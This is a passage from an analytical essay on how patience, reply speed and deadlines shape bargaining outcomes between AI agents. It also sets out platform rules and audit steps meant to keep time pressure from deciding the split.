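This is a good argument for giving A control first, but not for making its turn short. In the computing time example, if we use equal exponents instead of exponents based on patience, the Nash solution still gives A control first because A cares more about the near future. But A's turn lasts about 4.8 years instead of 1.4. A gets 91 percent of its ideal and B gets 79 percent, compared with 50 and 93 percent in the original deal. Both agreements respect the systems' time preferences, so the extra 3.4 years that B gains in the original deal come only from its ability to hold out during the talks.

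The reply is even weaker when the pressure comes from something unrelated to the system's values, such as slow responses, an early retirement date or a low discount factor in the prompt. Any of these can reduce the system's share. In the replacement example, both systems have the same time preference, and one still gets about 2 percent.

A more practical defence is that an agreement has to attract the parties that could block it. Critch warns that parties will build separate systems if sharing one isn't attractive enough, which could be worse for everyone. But attracting them only requires giving each side more than it would get without a deal. In the forest example, 80–60 and 18–91 both meet that condition, so a third party that sets the terms of the negotiation can choose between them.

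Equal exponents aren't neutral either, because the result depends on who counts as a party. If B entered the forest talks as two systems with identical aims, its values would have two thirds of the total weight and the agreement would move from 80–60 to about 67–67. An AI developer can create copies easily, so giving every system the same weight could reward whoever runs the most copies. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt avoid this by dividing a theory's credence among its copies, which leaves the theory's total unchanged.

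Early agreement might reduce some differences in bargaining power. Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* argues that deals made while nobody knows who will win tend to reflect mutual benefit more than power. In Forethought's example, the United States and China each have an even chance of gaining a decisive advantage, which would give the winner 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. If each side cares about the order of magnitude of its resources, this gamble is worth the same as 100 guaranteed units, while an even split would give each side 5,000. If the odds moved to 75–25, the gamble would be worth 1,000 units to the favourite and 10 to the other side, so the favourite could hold out for more.

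But even when neither country knows who will win, both can still know which is more impatient. If one discounted ten times as fast as the other and the weights followed their discount rates, the Nash solution would give the impatient country about 1,430 units instead of 5,000. That is still far better than the gamble, but it is less than a third of an even share, even though both countries were equally likely to win.

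## Choosing rules that keep time pressure from deciding the outcome

The operator of a bargaining platform can reduce the effect of patience and speed by changing the rules. For example, suppose two agents are dividing 100 dollars. The hurried agent discounts at 0.5 a year and needs 10 seconds to make a counteroffer. The patient agent discounts at 0.05 a year and needs 1 second. If the only rule is that they take turns, the hurried agent gets 1 percent, because its higher discount rate and slower replies both reduce its share.

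The shares below follow from the formulas in earlier sections, assuming short rounds and prices that can vary by tiny fractions of a cent. They are not taken from any paper.

| Rule | Hurried agent's share |
|---|---|
| Strict turns only | 1% |
| Random stop at a rate of 5 a year | 8% |
| Equal reply intervals | 9% |
| Equal intervals and the random stop | 48% |
| Equal intervals and a known end after a week, with a draw for the last offer | 50% |
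| Equal intervals and 22.50 dollars a year for the hurried agent during the talks | 50% |
| A mediator that uses equal weights and gets truthful reports | 50% |

### Equal reply intervals

The platform can hold every reply and deliver it at a fixed time, such as once a minute. Reply times then no longer affect the formula, and the hurried agent gets 0.05/0.55, or about 9%, of the surplus.

The interval must be longer than the slowest agent needs to reply. A minute would have been enough for both models that Zhu and colleagues considered, but a person who approves each message may need a day. Even with a one-day interval, three rounds of talks would reduce the hurried agent's payoff by only about 0.4 percent. Both sides' acceptances must follow the same schedule, because a delay in only one side's acceptances can shift most of the surplus.

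The fast agent can still use the rest of each interval to compare more counteroffers. Two agents with a private channel could also bargain outside the schedule, where the fast agent would regain its full advantage.

### A random stop for both agents

The platform can add a small chance, before each round, that the talks end for good. If breakdowns occur at a rate of 5 a year, this shared risk makes the two agents' effective discount rates almost equal.

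Ending the talks at random does little to limit the effect of time pressure unless both agents take equally long to reply. If the hurried agent takes ten times as long as the other, each of its refusals carries ten times the risk that the talks collapse.

At this rate, talks that last a week have a 9 percent chance of collapsing. At a rate of 1 a year, the chance is only 2 percent, but the hurried agent's share falls to 41 percent. At 50 a year, the hurried agent gets almost exactly half, but 62 percent of week-long talks collapse. In theory the agents avoid this risk by settling at once, but those in Liang and Xu's experiment needed about three rounds. With one round a day, talks of that length would have a 4 percent chance of collapsing at the first rate.

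Very short rounds cause a different problem. If the agents quote whole cents and a round takes less than about ten minutes, even an agent that expects all 100 dollars risks less than a cent by refusing an offer. Any division can then be an equilibrium again, so the platform needs longer rounds or smaller price increments.

An agent can weaken the rule by arranging a fallback. If the patient agent would gain 30 dollars elsewhere after talks collapse, the hurried agent's share drops from 48 to about 34 dollars. An agent could also pretend to be obstinate. Fanning shows that such imitation can cancel the effect of patience, but this result depends on fixed demands. With more complex demands, the split approaches that of an alternating-offer game without obstinate players, in which patience may matter again.

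The stop also has to be final. Cramton, in *Sequential Bargaining Mechanisms*, requires a good mechanism to be sequentially rational: at no point do both sides know that another mechanism would serve them better from then on. A random stop fails this requirement whenever it leaves a surplus unclaimed, because both owners would want to reopen the talks. If they expected to reopen nine out of ten stopped negotiations immediately, the effective stopping rate would be 0.5 a year and the hurried agent would get 35 percent.

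Even a credible stop gives an advantage to the agent that minds risk less. Muthoo (2000), in *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory*, states that risk aversion generally reduces bargaining power. The hurried agent would get a third of the money instead of half if it valued each gain at its square root and the risk of collapse were much larger than both discount rates.

### A round limit with a draw for the last offer

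When the agents know which round is last, whoever makes the final offer gets nearly everything, at least if the agents lose little by waiting. The platform can prevent this by drawing lots just before that round to decide who makes the offer. If the agents are splitting 100 dollars, each then expects to get about 50 on average by waiting, so neither will accept much less earlier.

This protects the hurried agent only if the end is near. Its share is almost 50 percent when the last round is a week away, 40 percent when it is a year away and 12 percent when it is ten years away. The platform should also set the deadline in rounds instead of seconds, because the agents in Sehgal and colleagues' study closed nearly all their deals under a message limit and very few under a time limit.

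Unlike the random stop, the draw carries no risk of collapse as long as the agents play as predicted. But if they reach the last round, the draw gives one of them 100 dollars and the other nothing. An agent that values money at its square root would accept a certain 25 dollars instead of the draw, so an opponent that makes the last offer before the draw can offer it 25. An agent that could predict that it would win the draw would hold out, so the platform must not generate the result until both sides have committed to their earlier replies.

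Sealed final offers would avoid the lottery. For the bicycle, both agents would name a price at the same moment and trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's. Patience would no longer matter at that step, but what each agent expects the other to name would. If both expect a price of 280 dollars, neither can gain by naming a different one, and the same is true of 220. If the buyer expects 220 and the seller expects 280, they would miss the deal.

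### Payments while the talks continue

Muthoo calls what a player receives during a disagreement its inside option, such as the benefit a seller gets from living in a house until it is sold. A platform can give the hurried agent an inside option. At an even split, the hurried agent loses 25 dollars a year by waiting and the patient agent loses 2.50. If a fund pays the hurried agent 22.50 dollars a year until the two agree, both lose 2.50 and the even split becomes the equilibrium. If the patient agent makes the payment instead, 11.25 dollars a year is enough, because each dollar paid reduces the hurried agent's loss and adds to the patient agent's.

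The platform has to know the discount rates to set the amount, so the hurried agent has a reason to exaggerate its hurry. If it claimed a rate of 1 a year, the platform would pay it 47.50 dollars a year from the fund, and the agent would end up with about 95 of the 100 dollars. Even if the payments from the fund are accurate, the two agents together lose only 5 dollars a year, so they have little reason to finish.

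Transfers also need a secure payment system, so *Automated Negotiation and Decision Making* prefers protocols that work without one. Owners can achieve the same effect privately, as in Muthoo's examples of a union that builds up a strike fund and a firm that stocks up on finished goods before wage talks.

### Showing both agents the remaining time

A countdown in every message can prevent accidental failures, as it did for some of the models Sehgal and colleagues tested, but it doesn't change the predicted split.

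An agent may still benefit from not knowing the time. *What Slips the Mind Stalls the Deal* (2025) models two parties that must choose between two courses of action and can't compensate each other with money. A player that has lost track of time may rationally refuse an ultimatum just before the deadline, because it believes a better offer could still come. The other player expects this and concedes to save the deal. An agent could gain by not reading the clock, as long as its opponent believed it hadn't. To prevent this, the platform should put the same countdown into both agents' inputs and record that each received it.

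### Reporting deadlines or values to a program

If each agent knows only its own deadline, alternating offers may do nothing to keep time pressure from deciding the outcome. In the model in Tuomas Sandholm and Nir Vulkan's *Bargaining with Deadlines*, the agent with the earlier deadline concedes everything, and in most cases neither discounting nor attitudes to risk change this. Sandholm and Vulkan also propose a protocol that implements the same outcome in dominant strategies, meaning that each agent has a best strategy whatever the other does.

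Under one simple rule, each agent reports its deadline to a program, which waits until the earlier reported deadline and then gives the whole surplus to the other agent. Suppose one agent's true deadline is Tuesday and the other's is Friday. If the first agent reports Saturday, it wins the surplus on Friday, too late to use it. Reporting Monday can't help it either, and could cause it to miss a surplus it would have won by reporting Tuesday. The wait encourages honest reports, because both agents would have reason to claim very late deadlines if the program settled at once.

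Such a protocol saves the agents from guessing, but the deadline still determines the outcome. It therefore suits someone who wants predictable talks, but not someone who wants the surplus divided on other grounds. An owner who can extend a deadline after seeing the reports could also defeat the protocol.

A mediator can ignore deadlines and discount rates. Each agent privately reports what every possible deal is worth to it and what it would get without a deal, which is its fallback. The mediator then picks the weighted Nash solution, using weights fixed in advance. The obvious way to cheat is to invent a fallback. If the hurried agent falsely claims a fallback worth 40 dollars, it gets 70. If both agents claim 60, the mediator finds no deal.

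Rules that reward honesty don't always produce it. Parco and Murphy (2012), in *Resistance to truthful revelation in bargaining*, had pairs of people bargain through simultaneous bids, with a bonus for reaching a deal. When the bonus was large enough, bidding truthfully was the best strategy whatever the other side did, yet people persistently shaded their bids away from their true values.

Language models can differ sharply in how reliably they bid their true value. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) ran a sealed-bid auction in which the winner pays the second-highest value, so bidding one's true value is always best. They ran it 30 times with each of two small models from Meta. The winning agent bid exactly its true value of 90 in all 30 auctions with Llama 4 Scout, but in only one with Llama 3.1 8B, whose winning bids ranged from 75 to 100. The agent with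 the highest value still won every time, and the errors did no harm because the second-highest value was 65. When a mediator divides a surplus, however, misreporting a value by a few dollars directly changes the split.

Cryptography can keep the agents' reports private, but it does not make them true. In *Device-Native Autonomous Agents for Privacy-Preserving Negotiations* (2026), a joint encrypted calculation reveals only whether the agents' acceptable price ranges overlap. It takes about 120 milliseconds, and the paper attributes an 8 percent increase in successful negotiations to it because it screens out hopeless ones. The agents also exchange evidence of which code they are running. Unless that evidence covers the written instructions, an owner can still change how patient the agent is told to be. *NDAI Agreements* (2025) places the agents inside secure hardware so that a seller can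 disclose an invention during the talks and the buyer cannot take it for free.

### Checking messages before they arrive

A platform also has to enforce its rules. Albayaydh and Zhao designed their system for Google's Agent2Agent protocol, a communication standard that lets agents negotiate but doesn't check whether the result is efficient or fair. A program between the two agents examines each message before passing it on. It returns messages that break a hard rule, such as an offer made after the final turn. Nobody can change the hard rules once the talks have begun. If an offer is worse for the sender than its previous one, the program lets it through but flags it as a possible mistake.

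Albayaydh and Zhao tested this on two goods that the agents valued differently. The best trade was worth 400 points in total, while splitting each good in half was worth 300. A fixed message format raised Llama 3.1 8B's average result from 68 to 76 percent of the best total, and adding the checks raised it to 78 percent. Llama 4 Scout's average rose from 71 to 84 percent with the format and was 83 percent with the checks added. The checks made results less variable for both models, but most of the average gain came from the format.

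Their bargaining format gives each turn a number but doesn't set the time between replies. If delay costs the agents money by the second, as in the running example, the hurried agent could still get only 1 percent even if every message passed the checks.

### Whether to aim for an even split

Bargaining theory can predict an even split but can't justify one. Binmore and colleagues write that the theory has "only peripheral relevance" to what a just agreement is or how a reasonable arbiter would settle a dispute.

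The best argument for correcting the effect of patience is that impatience often comes from need. Muthoo observes that poor people and poor countries tend to be more impatient to settle, so they get worse deals and inequality can grow. He sees minimum wages partly as a way to strengthen the bargaining position of long-term unemployed people, who would accept almost any pay. An agent that bargains for someone who needs rent money this week is in a similar position.

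But removing the effect of patience doesn't establish that each side deserves half. One side may have done most of the work that created the surplus, or may represent a thousand people while the other represents one. Splitting every item evenly can also waste value, as the 300-point division in Albayaydh and Zhao's test did. A better default is to look for the most valuable trade and then equally divide the gains beyond what each side would get without a deal, unless someone gives a reason to divide them differently.

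A platform can also use the same rules to give the agents unequal weights. With the random stop, the hurried agent gets two thirds if the patient agent's reply interval is a little more than twice the hurried agent's. With a near deadline and a random draw for who makes the last offer, the hurried agent gets about two thirds if it has a two-in-three chance of winning the draw.

If the two sides bargain over the weights, their patience affects that bargain too. The patient agent gets 99 percent under strict turns and 52 percent under equal intervals with a random stop, so its owner has a strong reason to reject the new rules. Busch and Muthoo find in *Power and Inefficient Institutions* that inefficient institutions are more likely to survive as bargaining power becomes more unequal. Their explanation is that a reform can weaken some players in later bargains, and those players can't be fully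 compensated for the loss.

The weights should therefore come from someone without a stake in the result, or from the parties before they know who will be in a hurry. A marketplace could publish default weights for all its users, but it may earn fees on completed deals and prefer fast settlements to fair ones. The conflict of interest is worse when a developer bargains with its own AI system, since the developer also controls the system's reply time, instructions and retirement date. An outside body would be a better choice in that case.

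### Setting up and auditing a bargain

Whoever sets up a bargain can take the steps in this order. An auditor who arrives later can check the records for the first five steps and then run the tests.

1. Write down what each side gets without a deal, and which deadlines apply to the owner and not just to the agent.
2. Fix the weights and record who chose them, before anyone knows the agents' speeds or deadlines.
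3. Set one reply interval, longer than the slowest reply including human approval, and long enough for a refusal to cost more than the smallest price step.
4. Choose how the talks end. For talks that should finish within days, a round limit with a draw for the last offer avoids the risk of collapse. A random stop is more suitable for open-ended talks, provided that the owners can't reopen them.
5. Show both agents the rounds and time remaining, and log every offer with the time it was ready and the time it arrived.
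6. Run trial negotiations in which only one thing changes at a time: the reply delay, the deadline, the discount factor, the opening price, or which model plays which role.
7. Compare the trial results with the weights from step 2, and repeat the trials whenever an owner changes its model or instructions.

The trials need about 50 negotiations per setting to detect a 20-percentage-point change, and about 190 to detect a 10-point change. These figures assume a standard deviation of 35 percentage points, about as large as in Liang and Xu's experiment, and an 80 percent chance of detection at the usual 5 percent significance level.

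If agents that reply faster get larger shares, time pressure may have decided the outcome. An auditor can test for this by delaying one agent's replies at random and checking whether its share falls. In a market with several sellers, the pattern may instead arise because assistants prefer the first proposal they receive. In *Magentic Marketplace*, this preference gave the fastest business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. *PriceBench* (2026), a test of how booking agents choose, checks each model for this habit and draws conclusions about the model's preferences only if it passes. An auditor can also check for the habit by shuffling the order in which identical proposals arrive.

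Concessions bunched at the end are weaker evidence that time pressure decided the outcome, because some agents follow a rule of holding out until late whatever the pressure. They are stronger evidence if only one side concedes late and that side has the earlier deadline or the higher waiting cost.

The most direct test is to swap the deadlines and keep everything else the same. If the buyer gets 30 percent with the earlier deadline and 70 percent with the later one, the deadline decided the split. If the buyer gets 70 percent both times, the cause is probably the model, the role or the opening offer. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) found that opening offers largely determined the final agreements of language-model agents, even when the agents accurately understood what the other side wanted. The trials should therefore keep the opening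 price fixed while the deadlines change.

A high rate of agreement isn't enough to pass the audit, because an agent that always gives in when time is short will close nearly every deal. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that bargain for individual users, concludes that an agreement doesn't show that an agent represented its user faithfully. The auditor should also compare each deal with the owner's instructions and fallback.
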